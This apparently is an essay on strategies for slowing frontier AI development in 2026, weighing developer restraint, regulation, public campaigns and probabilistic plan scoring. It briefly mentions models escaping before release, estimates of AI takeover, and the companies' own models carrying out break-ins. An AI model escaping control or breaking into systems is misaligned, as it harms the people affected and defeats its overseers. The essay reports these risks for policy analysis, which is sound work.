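Governments could remove most of the uncertainty. A company that slows down because a statute requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, and agencies can tell companies in advance which kinds of cooperation they will tolerate. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the tools they needed. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

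### Will competitors follow?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If AI development works like this, a cautious company that slows down just loses its lead to a reckless one.

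Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the situation may be less bleak. In an essay for the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. In this example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

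Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and a surviving world led by your country is worth 1. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × s, where s is how much you value a surviving world that neither country dominates. Going slowly is then better if s is more than 0.56, so you can prefer it even if you'd much rather your country led. But if the rival rushes, rushing is probably better for you too, since being first brings a lower risk and a better outcome.

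Each country therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because two players who trust each other have no reason to cheat. But a government that publicly assumes its rival will cheat makes cheating more likely.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the argument fails if one player doesn't believe in the danger, because that player will rush regardless, as Carlsmith acknowledges. It is also hard for developers to check whether others have slowed down. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever quietly continued could take the lead.

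A company that is far enough ahead can slow down for a while without anyone's cooperation, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." A developer with a four-month lead could stay ahead through a delay like Anthropic's six weeks, but not through a year-long one. Carlsmith is relatively optimistic that regulation could slow all the companies within one country at once.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the review of *AI 2027*'s predictions, thinks even that wouldn't be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international deal. Amodei has rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

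Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If a few extra months of research would make superintelligence safe, Amodei's plan could be enough. If it takes years, the companies can't secure that much time without help from governments, including China's.

### What one open-weight developer gave up

Any developer that publishes a model's parameters can undo everyone else's restrictions, but these companies sometimes show restraint. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot waited until November 4 to publish the parameters.

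Moonshot made this sacrifice even though other developers could release a better hacking model, but it gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous Kimi model. That model had scored 33 percent. The new one gained 48 points with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it.

If a developer removes material from an open-weight model's training data, users can't switch that protection off as they can a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, although they could use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, since much of it is ordinary programming skill. That would explain why Kimi's score stayed so high.

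Z.ai is a less encouraging example. It designed GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and held it back for only two weeks. Attackers can use any published model, so Moonshot's restraint did little to protect anyone while GLM-5.3 was available. But Moonshot did show that an open-weight developer will make some sacrifice, so asking the other developers to do the same wouldn't be absurd.

### Would companies use a safety method that costs 10 percent more?

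*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical solution to the alignment problem that makes training every model 10 percent more expensive. According to the post, the field probably wouldn't adopt it. Company leaders might promise to use the method as soon as they trained a model that seemed dangerous, but misjudge when that happened. The method might also be a collection of messy fixes that engineers had to adapt to each new design, and an engineer who didn't take the danger seriously would do this badly.

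Developers have since given some evidence about this. Moonshot accepted a lower score. OpenAI described its September pause as having "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic's six-week delay probably costs it more than a slightly larger computing bill would. Its investors didn't seem to mind, since its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, though, and a long delay might please them less.

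However, the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* found that developers needed stronger incentives to adopt even existing methods. A method that permanently adds 10 percent to the cost of every training run may also be harder to sustain than one dramatic pause after an accident.

The post still favors persuading insiders, because a few corporations fund most of the progress and the best researchers produce far more than average ones. It argues that doubling the time available would require convincing "just a few people", and recommends persuading particular leaders over appealing broadly to the industry. It also acknowledges that a shift to a new kind of AI could replace those leaders and undo the work.

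The post's argument applies at least as well to a regulator. If a law required all large developers to use the expensive method, none of them would gain an advantage by skipping it, and an inspector would have only a few companies to visit.

### Too few hands

Some critics think relying on these companies is wrong even if it works. Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI's dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and asks why the industry should police itself.

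Other critics suspect that Anthropic helps write safety rules as a business strategy. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for any generic competitor to get through. The worry is reasonable when the rules restrict the release of open-weight models, which are the main cheap alternative to Anthropic's products. It fits SB 53 less well, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the law's duties.

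Altman has also warned that power could end up with a handful of companies or people, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported in August. Carlsmith regards such a concentration of power as one of the main ways that restraint could do more harm than good. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, a government or an international body would need extensive control over those who could build it, and it might also use that control for purposes other than safety.

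The usual reply is that the companies already have this power, and that outsiders should at least be able to see how they use it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But the evaluators' access is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Amodei wants a law that would require such access at every leading company. If Congress passed it, the law would answer much of Karpf's objection.

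### Which risks can developers reach?

Developers have the most control over what happens inside their own companies. A superhuman system might escape before any customer has used it, so the people who train it, and anyone able to inspect or overrule them, are best placed to prevent this. They are also the only ones who can decide how much AI may do in building its successor. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

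Developers can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests and watching for suspicious customers, but only until an open-weight model matches the capabilities of theirs. How they can help defenders depends on whether they delay training or general release. If a leading company starts training six weeks late, the dangerous capability may appear six weeks later, provided that no competitor gets there first. If the company finishes the model on time and shares it only with defenders, the adaptation buffer gets longer, and defenders can see what they are preparing for. Altman said in July that AI companies might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden" itself. That would allow more time for a broad-adoption plan, but people would still have to use the time well.

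Developers can do very little about models whose parameters are already public, or about a server whose owner never installs updates. They also can't prevent the gradual loss of control that Bernardi and colleagues describe. For example, a ministry could hand its decisions to a model that behaves as its developer intended. If that developer refused to sell to the ministry, a competitor would probably sell it a model instead.

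## Can public pressure move those few developers?

Restaurants stopped buying eggs from caged hens because campaigners threatened their reputations, even though most diners didn't change what they ate. A safety plan could use public pressure in the same way, with some people voting, protesting or boycotting until a government or an AI company changes what it does. This would require far fewer people than a plan to change everyone's habits.

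A public pressure campaign would also involve more political steps. Enough people have to take part, someone in power has to decide differently because of them, and that decision has to reduce the danger. Campaigners tend to report participation because it is the easiest of these to count, but even a million signatures won't reduce the danger if governments and companies ignore them.

Public pressure changed a decision in 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how popular opposition reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and how 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium. About three months later, California's governor signed SB 53, which the moratorium might have blocked. How much removing the moratorium reduced the risk depends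 on how well SB 53 works.

### Lobby the few or rally the many?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how to win such decisions. Most have preferred an "inside game" of advising officials and taking jobs at AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AISI and parts of the EU's AI Act. These gains came quickly but were fragile. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its rules.

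Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025) that lobbying by experts worked in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI. They wanted briefings, and the experts who gave them could add their own policy advice. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of these experts and later founded AISI and hosted the first AI safety summit. By early 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on California's vetoed 2024 bill. In the United States, Republicans associated safety policy with Democrats and opposed it, while Democrats didn't care enough to campaign on it.

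This described Washington well, but Leicht also advised against another big fight in the California legislature. SB 53 passed there seven months later, so the older approach could still work in a friendly state.

In 2026 the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that political will has replaced research as the bottleneck in AI safety. The author disclosed the think tank role and told readers to discount the argument because of it. The main evidence is that companies neglect methods they already have. In one independent rating of their risk management, the best company scored 35 percent, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent.

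The post also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of the chance that AI takes over. Greenblatt gives about 45 percent if the world tries about as hard as it does now, and 19 percent under a strong international agreement that slows development. He originally put the second estimate at 7 percent. These are one person's guesses, and the revision shows how unsettled they are, but even a drop from 45 to 19 percent would be worth a lot of lobbying.

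The post recommends more direct advocacy to the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide policy, despite its talk of waking people up. Many of them have apparently never had a conversation about losing control of AI. It counts roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. It also describes a lobbyist who, working alone, organized a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

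The post reports that 40 of the 535 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, up from a handful in early 2023. It puts the doubling time at five and a half months, but growth from a handful to 40 in over three years implies a doubling time closer to a year. Reaching a majority would take about 15 more months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. These figures count only public discussion, and the author estimates that about three members have gone much further, including Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to require testing of frontier systems before release.

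Advocates of a mass movement doubt that AI safety lobbyists can beat such a well-funded industry. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks safety advocates can match the industry's power only by allying with organized groups of voters. Some activists also point to California's vetoed bill, which AI companies heavily opposed even though it was fairly modest. They argue that if moderate proposals don't win the industry's consent, advocates may as well ask for more and build the support to get it.

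Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argues more generally that movements suit a fast-moving, unpredictable technology. Its best example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

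Polls give some reason to think public pressure could work. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an October 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Leicht replies that people who support a policy may not base their vote on it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 percent named AI.

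Leicht also thinks a popular movement couldn't keep up with changes in AI. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be making an unworkable demand, and its members might see any new demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leicht prefers narrower groups, such as the youth organization Encode, that speak for people with a particular stake in AI.

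He does want public support and considers it one of the field's main assets, but he worries that if safety funders organize it, politicians will dismiss all of it as manufactured. That could happen, though politicians also dismiss unorganized public opinion.

### Is 3.5 percent of the population enough?

Activists often say that a movement can't fail once 3.5 percent of the population joins it. That would be about 12 million people in the United States, or one adult in 22, which sounds more achievable than changing everyone's behavior.

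The 3.5 percent figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan had assembled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns all sought to overthrow a government or win control of territory, according to the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had helped cause that outcome. In 2013 Chenoweth reported that every campaign whose largest single event drew more than 3.5 percent of the population had succeeded.

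Later research found exceptions. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) reports that more than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the uprising that began in 2011, which decisively failed. The New European adds Hong Kong, where organizers claimed that two million of the territory's roughly seven million people marched in 2019. Even the police estimate of 338,000 is more than 4 percent of the population. Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency and notes that most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent.

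The rule also doesn't establish that turnout causes victory. A crowd of that size usually means that many more people sympathize at home and that the government is already losing control. An organizer who got 3.5 percent of the population into the streets without that wider support might still lose. All the campaigns in the data took place before anyone was aiming for 3.5 percent, and Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold for movements that do.

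Matthews, a member of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, criticizes the group in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020) for building its strategy on the rule. The data behind the rule include no campaign for social change in a liberal Western democracy. An autocrat often falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them to switch sides. An elected government can respond more gently, for example by granting some demands or inviting the movement's leaders onto a committee.

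New Zealand's 2019 climate strike is a small test of public pressure. About 170,000 people, 3.5 percent of the population, joined it on September 27. Parliament passed a major climate law six weeks later, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so it's hard to say what the strike added.

The rule applies even less well to AI companies. They depend on engineers, investors and customers, and the protesters may include none of these. Twelve million American protesters would also have no obvious way to pressure Z.ai or Moonshot. And limits on AI would have to last through several elections, whereas a revolution is over when the government falls.

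### Voters against data centers

The largest public action on AI so far was a set of local votes on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) counts 13 states, but both report that the industry lost almost everywhere. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

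*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others banned all data centers. Several of the Ohio measures won around 70 percent of the vote or more. Some measures in other states were only advisory.

These votes changed decisions, and each needed only a majority of one community's voters. But they probably did little to make AI safer, because a company that can't build in Sunbury, Ohio, can look for another town. Local bans would slow the training of frontier models only if they spread so widely that computing power became scarce. That's possible, since Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses on construction, and Trapnell cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored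 a temporary ban. Companies could still build in other states or abroad, though.

Voters had reasons other than AI safety for opposing data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills and pollution. A company that built its own clean power plant and paid the neighbors well could satisfy many of these voters and still train the same model.

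The votes may matter more for what politicians learn from them. According to Ruddock, Leading the Future and its allies spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections and achieved little. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas could make AI companies disclose what happens inside them, which a zoning rule can't, but legislators would have to ask about dangerous capabilities as well as electric bills.

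### Protests, petitions and a boycott

Protests about superintelligence itself have been tiny. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Even if 200 people came, the 3.5 percent rule would require 60,000 times as many. In 2025, a few activists in Britain, India and the San Francisco area went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office.

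One of the movement's demands was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too. By November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing that companies limit their pace together. The summer's break-ins by the companies' own models are a more likely reason for this than the protests.

The Statement on Superintelligence has more than a hundred times as many signers as the July letter from AI company employees, but no major government has enacted the prohibition it asks for. Each employee who signed the letter probably has more influence, because a company can ignore a stranger's signature but would struggle to replace hundreds of researchers if they quit. Two months after the letter, Amodei called for a slower pace. The letter may have contributed to his decision, and the break-ins may have too.

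The QuitGPT boycott reported the largest numbers, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Its early claims, in the millions, included people who had only shared a post. By June 2026 it was reporting a narrower figure, 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That month, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cited an estimate of one billion monthly users from the research firm Sensor Tower. If everyone who pledged had used the app and then quit, it would have lost about 0.07 percent of its monthly users.

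ChatGPT lost market share to competitors. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini, and *ChatGPT se desploma y pierde millones de usuarios* (Miranda, 2026) describes gains for Claude as well. The boycott may explain a little of this, but people also switch because they like another chatbot better, and no reliable figure separates the two groups. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude is still using a frontier company's product. A boycott could reduce risk if it made companies compete on safety, but its organizers would have to tell the companies which safety measure would bring customers back.

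### How much did the nuclear freeze achieve?

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s got much further than any AI campaign has. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was short enough to fit on a placard. It also applied to both countries, so supporters could answer the charge that they wanted the United States to disarm alone.

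On June 12, 1982, about a million people, or 0.4 percent of the American population, demonstrated in New York. That fall, nuclear freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states and passed in all but Arizona.

Neither superpower ever adopted the nuclear freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but about three weeks later it voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In November 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

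In December 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. That was a real reduction, though not the one the marchers had asked for. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the antinuclear movement did a lot to push Reagan toward negotiation. Others give more credit to Gorbachev or to Reagan's own horror of nuclear war. The movement probably made a treaty more attractive to American politicians, but there would have been no treaty without a willing Soviet leadership.

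The treaty came seven years after Forsberg's call. A campaign that started now and moved at the same speed would get its treaty at the end of 2033, three years after the date by which Kokotajlo gives superintelligence even odds of arriving. Faster campaigns are possible, and the Senate voted on the moratorium after only weeks of pressure. But that campaign only had to stop a bill, which is usually easier than passing one and much easier than getting two rival powers to agree.

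The freeze campaign also had advantages that an AI campaign lacks. The weapons already existed, so a late treaty was still useful. Governments owned all of them, and satellites could count missile silos. Most people already knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city.

### Backlash, party politics and drifting demands

A movement can't choose everyone who acts in its name. In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Leicht cites research suggesting that radicals can help moderates as long as the public can tell them apart, and doubts that the public could if the same donors funded both. Supporters of a movement reply that political organizing gives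 angry people a peaceful way to act, and that decades of climate activism haven't led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. One attack doesn't settle the dispute, but a campaign should adopt rules against violence before any occurs.

A slower danger is that the pressure becomes partisan. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) presents QuitGPT as a response to OpenAI's power and ambitions. An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, promotes QuitGPT because of donations to Trump and OpenAI's alleged help to the immigration agency ICE. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did give $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee, so this appeal is effective with Trump's opponents, but it also gives Republicans a reason to defend the company. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, wants to avoid what happened with climate change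 in America, where a voter's party now predicts their position on the issue.

Opposition to AI companies can be bipartisan. Bannon and Democratic senators were on the same side of the moratorium vote, and people from both parties ran the campaign for bans in Ohio. But several Democrats won in November with campaigns focused on data centers, so the issue may look more partisan by 2028.

Demands can also drift away from frontier AI development. In a 2025 poll by the research organization Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every group examined. Organizers who want a crowd therefore have to talk about jobs, children, surveillance or electric bills. McCoy argues that these are symptoms of the same problem, a few unaccountable companies with enormous power. He may be right, but legislators can address each issue separately. They could limit data centers' effect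 on electricity prices and require age checks for chatbots, which might satisfy most of the coalition while the training of frontier models continued as before.

In February 2025, Leicht warned AI safety advocates against joining environmentalists to fight data centers. He feared that the advocates would get a short-term win and share the blame for every flaw in the resulting law. McCoy answers that Congress will write AI laws anyway, and that those laws will favor the groups that take part.

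Both concerns are reasons to pick a demand that applies to the developers themselves and still makes sense to someone worried about their job. One candidate is the law Amodei wants, which would give outside evaluators access to every leading AI company. The evaluators could hold the companies to account and check for dangerous capabilities, whereas banning large data centers in one town does neither.

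## How should a plan be scored, and when is a slow one worth starting?

A law that lets outside evaluators into every leading AI company could reduce the danger from AI, and so could a campaign to get every small firm onto automatic updates. A funder who can afford only one has to compare a plan that involves a few companies and a legislature with one that involves millions of firms. It helps to write down the same seven facts about each plan before estimating its chances.

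### Seven facts about a plan

The table describes two broad-adoption plans. One would move small firms onto automatic updates, and the other would use public pressure to win a treaty against building superintelligence.

| | Automatic updates | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Required coverage | No minimum, because each firm that updates gains something | Enough of the public to move at least two rival governments, then every capable developer |
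| Private benefit to each adopter | Fewer break-ins | Almost none, since one more supporter rarely changes the outcome |
| Available defaults | Suppliers can turn updates on for everyone | None until a law exists |
| Slowest step | Replacing equipment that no longer gets fixes | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Closest historical comparison | HTTPS, nearly eight years | The nuclear freeze, seven years from the first call to a different treaty |
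| Benefit from partial success | Roughly in proportion to coverage | Small, unless one country's ban slows everyone |
| Early sign that should end the plan | The main suppliers still refuse after a year | Neither government has agreed to talks by a date set in advance |

Giving each row a mark out of five and adding up the marks would be a mistake, because one impossible step can make a plan fail even if it does well on everything else. A treaty campaign with a million volunteers still fails if the Chinese government won't negotiate. But a good default can make up for a weak private benefit.

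### Who does what, and by when?

Many theories of change have arrows but no names or dates. "Firms become aware of the danger and update their software" is really a hope. A usable step names somebody, says what they will do, and gives a date and a number that an outsider could check. An invented schedule for the update plan might look like this:

| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 suppliers whose products small firms use most | Turn on automatic updates in new versions | June 2027 |
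| The same suppliers | Switch over existing customers who don't object | December 2027 |
| The government | Pay for a million replacements for unsupported devices | March 2028 |
| IT contractors | Install them | December 2029 |
| A survey team | Test a random sample of firms' systems | Every six months |

If a plan includes names and dates, readers can check whether the people to carry it out exist. For example, a million replacements at two hours each would keep about 700 contractors busy full-time for 21 months. The same arithmetic would have revealed Project Glasswing's shortage of maintainers in advance.

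The government can arrange its funding while the suppliers are still working, but contractors can't install a device before somebody has bought it. The plan's finishing date depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which engineers call the critical path. Speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't make the plan finish sooner.

Each step also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about chains of events that lead to catastrophe, where support for one link doesn't automatically support the rest. The same applies to chains of events meant to prevent catastrophe. A successful trial of automatic updates with 20 suppliers would be no evidence that a garage owner will let a contractor replace the old server.

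A plan's schedule should list from the start the signs that would end the plan, because people are good at explaining away delays. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students why they had finished past projects later than they predicted. The students mostly gave reasons that were external, temporary and specific to that occasion, which let them feel that the next project would be different. People running a campaign whose suppliers have refused for a year will likewise explain the refusals as the result of an unusually bad year.

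### A race between two uncertain dates

Neither the plan's finishing date nor the deadline is certain. Let f(t) be the probability density of the plan finishing after t years, and let S(t) be the probability that the deadline hasn't arrived by then. If the two dates are independent,

P(in time) = ∫ f(t) S(t) dt

with t running from zero to infinity. In other words, take every possible finishing date, multiply its probability by the chance that there is still time left, and add up the results. Suppose a plan is equally likely to take one year or five, and there is an 80 percent chance that the deadline is more than a year away and a 40 percent chance that it is more than five. The plan then has a 60 percent chance of finishing in time.

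The integral has a simple answer if every duration is exponential, meaning that the event is equally likely to happen in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet. A step with a mean duration of m years finishes at a rate of 1/m per year, and a deadline with a mean of D years arrives at a rate of 1/D. The step comes first with probability

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/D) = 1 / (1 + m/D)

Because the waits are exponential, whenever a step finishes before the deadline, the expected time left is still D years, however long the step took. The chance of completing all the steps is therefore the product of 1/(1 + m/D) over the steps, where m is each step's mean duration in years.

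Two invented plans address the same danger. The broad plan has four steps averaging 1.5 years each, and a 50 percent chance of working given unlimited time. The developer plan has two steps averaging half a year each, and a 30 percent chance of working given unlimited time. If D is 4, each step of the broad plan has a 1/(1 + 1.5/4), or 73 percent, chance of finishing before the deadline. All four steps finish in time 28 percent of the time, and multiplying that by the 50 percent chance of working gives the broad plan a 14 percent chance of success.

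| | D = 4 years | D = 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad plan finishes in time | 28% | 68% |
| Broad plan finishes in time and works | 14% | 34% |
| Developer plan finishes in time | 79% | 94% |
| Developer plan finishes in time and works | 24% | 28% |

The ranking reverses because a later deadline helps the broad plan much more than the developer plan. The developer plan usually finishes in time even with the early deadline, and its score can never exceed 30 percent. The broad plan could reach 50 percent, but it usually runs out of time when D is four years. The two plans score the same when D is about nine years.

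D is the mean wait until the deadline, and an exponential wait has even odds of ending before 0.69 of its mean, so a D of nine years means even odds that the deadline arrives within about six. Kokotajlo's even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2030 correspond to a D of about 5.8 years, which gives the broad plan 20 percent and the developer plan 25 percent. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives 2038 as the median date for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. That forecast gives the broad plan 36 percent and the developer plan 28 percent. Two well-informed people could therefore agree about everything in both plans and still fund different ones because their forecasts differ.

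The broad plan also scores much higher if it gives some benefit along the way. If each completed step delivers a quarter of the total benefit and D is 4, the plan's expected benefit rises from 14 to 24 percent of the maximum, level with the developer plan.

### What the exponential assumption distorts

A step with an exponentially distributed duration can finish implausibly fast. If it averages 1.5 years, it has a 49 percent chance of finishing within one year, and legislators or equipment makers rarely move that quickly. If each step of the broad plan took exactly 1.5 years, the plan's score would fall from 14 percent to 11 percent with D at 4 and would hardly change with D at 15.

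The exponential deadline is equally odd. With D at 4, there is a 22 percent chance that the deadline arrives in the coming year, and if it doesn't, the chance for the following year is again 22 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is small now but growing could use a Weibull curve instead, where

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the yearly risk rises (k above 1), falls (k below 1) or stays constant (k = 1, the exponential case). With k at 2 and fixed step lengths, the broad plan scores 9 percent and the developer plan 29 percent if the mean is 4 years, but 44 and 30 percent if it is 15 years. A rising risk therefore makes the choice of plan depend even more on the forecast.

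Ord made a similar correction in another field in February 2026. Ord had modeled AI agents as failing at a constant rate during long tasks, but concluded from new analysis that the rate falls as a task goes on. The two models' predictions differ mostly for very short and very long tasks.

The exponential curve can also be too pessimistic about very slow plans. Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything by US presidential term: 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. A plan that finishes in January 2033 would therefore have a 37 percent chance of being in time, and one that finishes four years later would have 24 percent. An exponential curve with the same median gives similar figures, about 35 and 18 percent. But Kokotajlo gives a more than 10 percent chance to dates after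 2050, while the exponential curve gives them less than 2 percent.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the two dates are independent. Faster AI might bring the deadline closer and also speed up the plan's technical steps. A frightening accident could make the public more cooperative. A plan to slow AI development works by delaying the deadline. If the developers' restraint raised D from 4 years to 6, the broad plan's score would rise from 14 percent to 20 percent, even if the plan itself didn't change.

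### Can a long list of steps make anything look impossible?

A critic can get a low score for almost any plan by dividing it into more steps. If a plan has six steps and each seems 70 percent likely to succeed, multiplying gives the plan a 12 percent chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump needed to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had survived four. Silver's estimates implied a 25 percent chance that he would survive the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

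Yudkowsky describes several ways this method goes wrong. One is that the probability for each step should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but people find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their estimates for the later steps. If 20 large suppliers did turn on automatic updates, the cause would probably be a new law or a terrible attack, which would also make the later steps easier. With 70 percent for the first step and 90 percent for each of the other five, the plan has a 41 percent chance instead of 12 percent.

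People also overlook alternative routes to success. A campaign that fails to persuade firms to replace their old servers might still succeed if insurers refuse to cover those servers. People also tend to choose middling probabilities because 95 percent sounds overconfident. Six steps at 95 percent each give a 74 percent chance of success, while six at 50 percent give less than 2 percent. A motivated skeptic can lower the estimate further by adding steps.

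Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps and there is only one route to success. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that the alternative routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. A reader also recalled that the top forecasters in a well-known forecasting project used the method all the time.

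It seems reasonable to keep listing the steps, since a planner needs them anyway, and to check the product of their probabilities in two ways. Before giving a probability for each step, the planner should describe a world in which the earlier steps succeeded, including why they did. Someone else should estimate the whole plan's chance of success directly from similar past efforts. If one gets 12 percent and the other gets 40, they can look for the step or the route to success that explains the gap.

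### Why plans finish late

The opposite error is to expect a plan to finish too soon. Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, but those who finished took 55.5. Only 30 percent finished by the date they gave as their most accurate prediction, and fewer than half finished by the date they predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

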